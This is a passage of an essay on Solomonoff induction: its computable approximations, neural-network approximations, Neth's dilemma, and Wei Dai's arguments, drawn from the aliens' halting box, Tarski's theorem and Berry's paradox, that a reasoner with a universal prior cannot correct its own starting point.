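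The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose some machine could decide whether any program's output converges or fluctuates forever, perhaps after revising its answer finitely many times. We could then write a program that runs this machine on the program itself. The program keeps flipping its output between 0 and 1 while the machine's current answer is "converges", and leaves its output alone while the answer is "fluctuates". If the machine settles on "converges", the program flips forever, and if it settles on "fluctuates", the program's output converges, so the machine is wrong in both cases.

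If philosophy works like a general Turing machine, no general method can show whether a philosophical debate, such as the one about free will, will ever end. Somebody might still prove this for philosophy in particular, but they would first need a description of how philosophy works, which a solution to metaphilosophy would provide. Even if the debate did end, philosophers could have permanently agreed on a mistake.

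### What an uncomputable definition is good for

Dai calls Solomonoff induction "very far from perfect", which leaves open whether it is an ideal that practical reasoners approximate or is itself an approximation to a better ideal. He seems to lean towards the second view. In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, he cites a post titled "Apparent Unformalizability of 'Actual' Induction" as describing one problem with our current understanding of what it means to do science.

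Schmidhuber's results also favor the second view. He constructs a wider prior, based on machines that can edit their output as long as each edit moves it later in alphabetical order. This prior gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any prior of Solomonoff and Levin's type gives it. But among all the priors that a general Turing machine can approximate, none dominates all the others. The mixture is therefore best only within a particular class of priors.

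Advocates reply that a definition can guide people who can't follow it exactly. In 1997 Solomonoff called his method a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems. Sterkenburg compares this to ideal epistemology, the study of norms of rationality that real people can only approximate. The general case for such ideals seems good. For example, nobody can play perfect chess, but Shannon's definition of it explains why searching more moves ahead usually helps.

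*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a newer defence, which starts from a puzzle. Suppose a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. We know that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we want to predict where it maps 0. There are 19^16 functions that fit these facts, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one in nineteen of them maps 0 to any given number. Someone with no preference among functions therefore has no reason to prefer 0 to any other answer. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help, because predicting the next function from earlier ones is a problem of the same form. Every learner must therefore start with some bias that it didn't get from data.

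They propose favouring what is accessible from our current position, by defining the mixture on a machine that can look up all the information we already have. Another predictor can then do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data, for instance because somebody copied the answers into it. Nobody can run the mixture, but the theorem is still useful because it shows where any advantage over the mixture must come from.

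Anyone who wants a prediction today still has to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg argues that if a program decides when to stop, the calculation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, which is vulnerable to Putnam's argument, and that if no program could make the decision, computation could never really attain the ideal.

### Approximations that people have built

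The most direct way to approximate M is to put limits on its definition. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein et al., 2024) counts only programs up to a certain length, runs each for a fixed number of steps, and cuts off the output at a fixed length. As all three limits grow, the result approaches M. In the toy table, a tight limit on steps could produce any of the three predictions.

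Schmidhuber's speed prior makes running time part of the prior. Everything the fastest general search can't compute within time t should have a total prior probability of 1/t. From this, Schmidhuber derives that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2^n times longer than it has lasted so far, and that apparently random events such as radioactive decay must follow some hidden pattern. A philosopher with a similar prior would doubt any answer that takes a very long argument to reach. That may be sensible for somebody with limited time, but it isn't obvious that philosophical truths are quick to find.

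Other approximations restrict the class of hypotheses. Context-tree weighting considers only sources in which the next symbol depends on the last few symbols. How many symbols matter can depend on what they are, and each rule for how far back to look is represented by a tree. There are 5 trees if we look back at most two symbols, 677 for four and 458,330 for five. The method computes an exact weighted average over all of them without listing them, by combining the averages for shorter and longer contexts. Joel Veness and colleagues used it in 2011 as the predictor in a scaled-down version of AIXI, which learned to play small games such as tic-tac-toe and a simplified form of poker.

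Context-tree weighting misses patterns that a few lines of code could describe. Suppose every hundredth symbol is a 1 and the others are 0, and the method looks back 24 symbols. After 24 zeros in a row, its context is the same whether there have been 24 zeros or 99. So it learns to give each 1 a probability of about 1/76 and never improves.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They ran random programs on a small universal machine and trained the networks to predict its output, using log loss. A network with enough capacity and unlimited training would reproduce the limited mixture, because that minimises the loss. They also showed that sampling programs from a better distribution than the uniform one gave 137 times as many interesting programs without losing universality.

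Measuring how close a network comes to the best predictor requires knowing what the best predictor does. Grau-Moya and colleagues could make this measurement for the sources that context-tree weighting covers, since the weighted average over trees is optimal there. They trained networks of several designs and sizes on such sources and compared their total loss on 6000 sequences of 256 symbols. Larger networks did better in every design. The largest Transformers (the design behind today's language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory) matched the optimal method. These experiments, though small by current standards, show that networks can learn to average over a large class of hypotheses, but nobody can make the same comparison for the full mixture.

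Later work makes bolder claims but tests them less directly. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose that Transformers approximate Solomonoff induction better than any other existing sequence prediction method, and discuss evidence for and against this. Sterkenburg describes a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random and looked at which yes-or-no function it computed. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit in its description when compressed by a standard method, and they noted a similarity to Solomonoff's prior. Ebtekar and colleagues think that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but call their evidence preliminary.

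Sterkenburg doubts that it means much to say that a network approximates Solomonoff induction, because any computable method counts as an approximation on some machine. We could rig a universal machine much as Müller did, but so that the program 0 means "always predict 1". If we limit programs to one symbol, the mixture contains only "always predict 1", and the other programs enter as we raise the limit. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to name the machine and measure how far the network's predictions are from those of Solomonoff induction on that machine.

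He is also sceptical of the ideal as advice for people who build learning systems. It doesn't determine which of the infinitely many universal mixtures to aim for, or which of two approximations is better in the short run. And every approximation loses the universal reliability that made the mixture attractive. He thinks the only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather researchers study their methods' actual biases and ask where those biases suit the data.

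### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction object that its prior depends on the choice of universal machine and that the prior is uncomputable. Defenders reply to the first objection that universal priors converge, and to the second that the prior has computable approximations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that the two replies don't work together, because computable approximations need not converge.

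The toy machine shows how this can happen. Suppose one person uses only programs of up to 3 bits and another uses programs of up to 4 bits. The first has only "all ones" and the fair coin, while the second also has "alternating". If the data are 10101010..., the second person soon gives the next symbol a probability of 0.996, which then approaches 1, while the first keeps giving it one half. Their predictions diverge even though both update correctly on the same evidence.

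The general argument relies on Putnam's result that every computable predictor making full use of the laws of probability gives probability zero to some computable sequence, namely the one that does the opposite of what it predicts. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, so one can give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that one of the two must then give positive probability to shared evidence pushing them towards maximal disagreement. In the toy case this probability is 1/7, the share of starting weight that the second person gives to "alternating".

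If we required everyone to use approximations with the same blind spots, we would be ruling out some computable patterns in advance, which the mixture was supposed to make unnecessary. Another reply is that a person can hold the true universal prior and use approximations only to calculate it. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem, but doubts that any physical reasoner could hold a prior that it can't compute.

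The dilemma seems less damaging for two people who can share their predictors. They can average the two, and the average is computable and has a total loss at most one bit higher than that of either predictor. They still can't guarantee in advance that it will do nearly as well as everyone else's predictor, because the average also predicts some computable sequences badly. Philosophers could pool their methods this way, but only if each school first wrote its method as a rule that assigns probabilities.

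### Closeness when no answers arrive

In ordinary prediction, we can tell that a method is far from the Solomonoff mixture without knowing what the mixture would predict. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a constant, so a method that keeps falling further behind some known rival can't be close to the mixture. This test needs a steady supply of outcomes, which most of philosophy doesn't have.

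Dai faces this difficulty when he asks what to do with a general Turing machine that solves important problems in a way nobody understands. We could train a machine-learning system to imitate its visible behaviour, but he thinks we would have no good way to know whether the copy would eventually converge on different answers unless we had already worked out how the original operates.

Stability is an unreliable substitute for outcomes. If we gave a reasoner more and more time and trusted the answers that stopped changing, we could still trust a wrong one. The first estimate in the toy table might stay at 0.5 for a billion steps before dropping to 0.004, and the justified-true-belief account of knowledge also lasted a long time.

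Another substitute is agreement among different reasoners. In the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, the commenter who proposed building better and better models of philosophy would gain confidence if the models kept agreeing as they improved, in the weak sense that each found the others' answers acceptable. Such agreement would be some evidence, especially if the models came from very different sources. But two people who both consider only programs of up to 3 bits will agree about the alternating sequence, and both will wrongly keep treating it as coin flips.

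We could test a method on questions that philosophers used to argue about but that now have answers, such as whether physical space must obey Euclid's geometry. We would give the method only what people knew before the answer arrived and see how much probability it gives to the right one. Suppose that, on ten such questions, one method gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 each time and another gives it 0.6. Their total log losses are 3.2 and 7.4 bits, so the evidence favours the first by about 18 to 1.

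That would be useful, but today's methods come from people who already know how those questions turned out. Ebtekar and colleagues describe this kind of advantage, in which a predictor does well because its code contains information about the data. Even a method with no such information would have been tested only on questions that eventually became mathematics or science, and its success there might not carry over to other philosophical questions.

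Without a way to measure closeness, it's hard to justify replacing human philosophers with an approximation. If nobody can work out how the process operates, Dai suggests putting "layers and layers of protection" around it while it runs.

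## Whether such a reasoner could correct its own starting point

Approximations to Solomonoff's mixture inherit its mistakes. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai argues that the universal prior is wrong and that a Bayesian reasoner who starts with it could not discover this, although human philosophers apparently can. He also argues that the reasoner could not discover that Bayesian updating is sometimes wrong.

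Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero whatever the data, so the reasoner can never come to believe one that its prior left out. The rule also has no step in which the reasoner could examine the prior and reject it.

If Dai is right, the best formal model of scientific reasoning describes a mind that can't do philosophy. He finds it intuitively obvious that a mind unable to see these errors is defective, and that they are objectively errors rather than quirks of human thinking. But he asks how we could tell whether that intuition is correct.

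Counterfactual mugging is a standard example of the trouble with updating. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average. Once you have seen tails and updated, paying just costs you $100. In the discussion of *Does Solomonoff Always Win?*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it, a commenter points out that AIXI would refuse because it updates. People disagree about whether refusing is a mistake, but AIXI cannot consider the question.

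### The aliens' box

Dai's main case against the universal prior comes from an older piece, *is induction unformalizable?* (2005). Dai imagines that aliens offer to sell us black boxes that solve the halting problem, the task of telling for any program whether it will ever stop. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. But the AI that protects Earth from fraud uses the universal prior, which gives uncomputable devices zero probability, so it forbids the sale and attributes the sample's correct answers to chance. Dai concludes that the universal prior doesn't fully capture what we mean by induction, because enough evidence could convince us, unlike the AI, that the box works.

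Contrary to the story, the AI wouldn't keep attributing the box's success to chance. It could compare two computable hypotheses about the answers that scientists can check. Under the "luck" hypothesis, an answer agrees with what the program later does half the time. Under the "trust" hypothesis, the answers look like coin flips but always agree with what the program later does. Suppose "trust" takes 50 more bits to write. Each successful check doubles its odds against "luck", so after 100 checks it is favored by 2^50 to 1, or about 10^15 to 1. At one query an hour, that takes just over four days. The AI would then rely on the box for its predictions, as people would. But it still couldn't give any weight to the claim that the box is right about every program.

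No finite set of tests can establish that claim. Suppose scientists ask the box whether each of a million programs ever stops. A computer given only the number that do could reproduce every answer by running all the programs side by side until that many had stopped, then answering "never" for the rest. That number takes at most about 20 bits to write, so the mixture includes a fairly short program that has imitated the box perfectly so far. When that imitation goes wrong, another with a larger number can replace it. A person could keep believing that the box is genuine while the mixture moved from one imitation to the next.

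People can expose any particular imitation by writing a program that works out the imitation's answer about that same program and then does the opposite. But this program has to run longer than the imitation, and some imitations would run longer than anyone could wait.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, replying to Dai in *RE: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), argues that a finite mind can't distinguish "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", because no evidence it could understand would favor one over the other. A correct model of its induction must therefore give both claims the same probability. He thinks we can formalize induction only by basing probabilities on the evidence a particular system has experienced, and that paradoxes like Dai's then never arise.

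Goertzel is right about the evidence, but that doesn't make the probabilities equal. Anything uncomputable is also uncomputable with limited resources, so "uncomputable" can be less probable than "uncomputable with limited resources" but never more probable. Someone who starts out thinking that a perfect imitation is ten times as likely as a genuine box will still think so after seeing the evidence, because it fits both equally well. Dai's objection is only that the universal prior makes these odds infinite. To remove the difference, Goertzel would have to treat claims as equivalent whenever no experience could separate them. That rule would also end the dispute between platonists and nominalists, and most of them would not accept it.

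### Moving to a stronger language

Basing the prior on a more powerful computer, such as a Turing machine with a built-in halting box, would give the aliens' claim a positive weight. But this machine can't solve the halting problem for its own programs. Dai points out that whatever kind of computer we choose, the prior will give zero weight to the existence of a more powerful kind.

Dai's prior based on descriptions in a formal theory, such as set theory, skips all these levels. It covers every kind of halting box that set theory can describe, but *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* uses a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski to show that priors of this type fail too:

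1. A prior based on descriptions in a language gives weight only to things that the language can describe.
2. In any sufficiently strong language, no formula picks out exactly the true sentences of that language. This is Tarski's theorem.
3. A device that correctly labels every sentence of the language true or false therefore has no finite description in it.
4. So if an alien claims to have such a device, the prior gives the claim zero probability.
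5. We would give the claim a small but positive probability, so the prior does not match our own idea of induction.

The proof of the theorem uses a version of the liar paradox. If a formula could pick out the true sentences, we could use it to build a sentence that is true exactly when the formula does not pick it out.

A stronger language can describe truth in the weaker one, but the same problem then arises one level up:

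| Basis of the prior | What gets zero weight |
|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | A box that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs |
| Programs that can consult such a box | A box that solves the halting problem for those programs |
| Descriptions in set theory | A device that decides the truth of every sentence of set theory |
| Descriptions in a language that can define truth in set theory | A device that decides the truth of every sentence of that language |

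Averaging over the levels, with a weight of 1/2 on the first, 1/4 on the next, and so on, doesn't help. Describing this average takes a language that can talk about all the levels at once, and a device that decides truth in that language would get zero weight. In the 2012 discussion, Dai asked for a method that gives some weight to a truth-deciding device for any formal language, or a principled reason for giving it none. Yudkowsky replied that no language in any collection can define truth for the whole collection.

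Yudkowsky also questioned whether we should give the device a nonzero probability. Suppose it decides the truth of every statement about the universe and is itself part of the universe. We could ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question. Neither answer can be right, so no such device could exist, and its probability should be zero.

Dai answered that his device decides sentences of a particular logic, not statements about the universe. Since the logic can't describe the device, a universe containing it needs a stronger logic, and the device's answers concern only something simpler than the universe. This seems to me a good reply. A box that decides every sentence of arithmetic could sit on a table without contradiction, because no sentence of arithmetic mentions the box or the table. (Arithmetic can encode statements about programs, but by Tarski's theorem no program behaves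 as the box does.)

Yudkowsky then tried to describe the device within the logic, as one that prints "true" for whatever holds in every set. Dai's counterexample was the sentence that denies the axioms of set theory. He argued that it holds in every set, because no set is large enough to make all the axioms true, but that it is false of the universe of sets as a whole. Yudkowsky replied that some sets are large enough, and doubted that there is a single universe of all sets for the device to describe. Both said the question was beyond their expertise, and the discussion ended there.

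### The argument from Berry's paradox

Dai's other general argument, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009), needs no theory of truth. It considers any definite prior P and the threshold 1/3^^^3, where the arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below.

This is the Berry argument from earlier, with x as the smallest number to which P assigns a probability below that threshold. Because x has such a short description, its probability should have been much higher.

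Suppose P gives n the probability 2^(−n), and x is the first number with a probability below one in a thousand. Then x is 10, because 2^(−10) is 1/1024. A program can find x this way for any computable P, so no computable prior favours everything with a short program. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's prior, which isn't computable, unless a prior should also favour things whose descriptions people can understand but can't compute from.

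Some commenters on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asked why they should. Dai asked how anyone could be sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone build a device to find x and show it to us. One commenter replied that we should then redefine "computable" to include whatever the device outputs. That is sensible advice, but a reasoner with a fixed universal prior couldn't follow it.

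Another commenter noted that P might be long and complicated, and that the description of x has to include a description of P. This objection defends P only if P is extraordinarily long. If describing P takes a million bits, x should still get a probability of roughly 2^(−1,000,000), which is vastly more than 1/3^^^3.

In the 2009 thread, Abram Demski, another member of the mailing list, doubted that description length should be the only thing that determines a prior. Dai responded with a version of the argument that uses dominance instead of description length. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, he takes the first object to which P gives less than 1/3^^^n. A new prior P′ gives this object 1/3^n, and gives every object not chosen this way a fixed fraction of what P gives it. For n = 2, P′ gives the object 1/9, while P gives it less than one part in 7.6 trillion, so P′ exceeds P by a factor of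 more than 800 billion. These factors grow without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′. If one language in Tarski's series can define P, the next can define P′, so this argument also applies again each time we strengthen the language.

Every candidate fails in this way, so the failure can't be a reason to prefer one to another. Dai said in a comment on *Does Solomonoff Always Win?* that he doesn't really understand what his paradox shows. He suspects that it belongs to a group of related problems that one major insight would resolve. Demski thought a good theory might remain subject to the paradox but explain why that is acceptable.

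### Does the mistake cost anything?

Yudkowsky offered an explanation of that kind in reply to Dai. He said that Solomonoff's prior is meant to predict the universe nearly as well as any computable method can, not to assume that the universe is computable. If people reason computably, even about uncomputable things, the mixture already includes their reasoning. This defends the prior as optimal rather than reliable. Dai agreed that a computable human couldn't beat the mixture in a prediction game, but soon looked for other ways it could lose.

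*Does Solomonoff Always Win?* compares several games on a sequence that may be uncomputable. When players state probabilities and the score is log loss, the regret bound applies. But in another game, each player calls 0 or 1, winning a dollar for a correct call and losing one for an error. If each symbol is the opposite of the mixture's call, the mixture has lost $100 after 100 rounds. If 60 of those symbols were ones, a player who always called 1 has won $20. With any other split, the better of always calling 1 and always calling 0 would at least break even.

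The mixture's probabilities approach one half on such a sequence, so the game turns tiny errors into losses of whole dollars. Yudkowsky considered the example unfair because it needs an adversary cleverer than the predictor. The post describes this objection as convincing at first, but argues that calling such adversaries rare would require a prior over all mathematical possibilities, including uncomputable ones. Berry's paradox suggests that no adequate prior of that kind exists.

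Dai then found an example without an adversary, a betting game on a sequence of ones and zeros. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the longest time an n-state Turing machine can run before stopping, among those that stop, and it grows faster than any computable function. The sequence consists of runs of ones with lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, separated by zeros. In each round, a player bets either on 0, which pays 1 if the next digit is 0 and nothing otherwise, or on 1, which always pays 2^(−100).

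Someone who knows how the sequence works can prove that, after the first few rounds, always betting on 1 is the best computable strategy. The Solomonoff reasoner bets on 0 whenever it assigns 0 a probability above 2^(−100). This includes rounds that are easy to describe from the data so far, such as the one at twice the length of the last run. Dai argues that, after the early runs, these bets never win. Each loses only 2^(−100), but the reasoner makes more of them in every run, so its shortfall grows without limit.

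The human never calculates the probability of a zero and only proves that one bet is better than the other. This doesn't conflict with the regret bound, which compares rules that assign numbers. In 2010, Yudkowsky accepted that a reasoner that represented the world in logic might make better decisions than Solomonoff induction in an uncomputable world, though not better predictions of its observations. The example favours the human, who is told what the sequence is, and it's much harder to say how anyone could find this out from the data.

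How much a halting box helps its owner outpredict the mixture depends on whether the mixture also receives the box's answers. Someone with a private box could calculate each digit of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, while the mixture would treat the sequence of digits as random. But if both receive the box's answers as data, the owner's method is a computable rule applied to those data, and the regret bound covers it.

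### Theories of one's own reasoning

A reasoner can switch from one prior to another if it starts with a broader prior that includes both. Suppose prior A is the toy mixture of "all ones", the fair coin and "alternating", and prior B adds the 6-bit program "repeat 110 for ever". A reasoner starts out 99% confident in A and 1% in B. B assigns the data 110110110 a probability 65 times as high as A does, which leaves the reasoner still slightly preferring A. After twelve symbols the ratio is 513, and the reasoner favours B by about 5 to 1. Its real prior was the weighted average of A and B all along, so this apparent correction was an ordinary update within that prior, and no data will lead the reasoner to a pattern that both A and B leave out.

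The same is true of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Dai notes that its proofs depend on fixed axioms about the environment, which serve as a prior. He would also want the machine to look for *likely* improvements, because people act on mathematical claims they haven't proved. But he didn't know how to write axioms that assume only that the environment probably has a short mathematical description.

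Human brains may also run on some fixed rule that they can't escape. Nobody was born with the universal prior, so philosophers who reject it haven't necessarily corrected their own starting point. Dai found that a written theory of induction conflicted with his own judgement about an imagined box, and he wasn't sure which to trust. He ended his 2005 message by asking whether induction can't be formalized, whether nobody has found the right formalism yet, or whether our intuition is flawed.

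Solomonoff's reasoner makes no such comparison, because it has no theory of itself. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggests using a mathematical theory of agents to model agents that do have one. One such agent might invent a theory of agents to improve its own thinking. Another might learn a formal language and translate into it some of its intuitive knowledge, perhaps about its own values. The commenter would count these as special cases of philosophical reasoning, but doubts that a general theory of philosophy is possible, because "philosophy" may only be a name for subjects without agreed criteria of success.

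By the commenter's informal standard, a philosophical answer is good if, after enough reflection, it seems intuitive, consistent and simple. In a formal version, simplicity would come from a prior, intuition would come from the part of the agent's reasoning that it can't inspect, and the agent would learn to check for consistency. These are suggestions about what a model could contain, and nobody can yet calculate anything from them. But they do give intuition a specific role, because an agent's theory of itself has to match its intuitions.

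Another commenter objected that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers tend not to converge. Two agents of this kind could each develop a theory that fits its own judgements perfectly and still disagree about whether to give the aliens' claim any probability.
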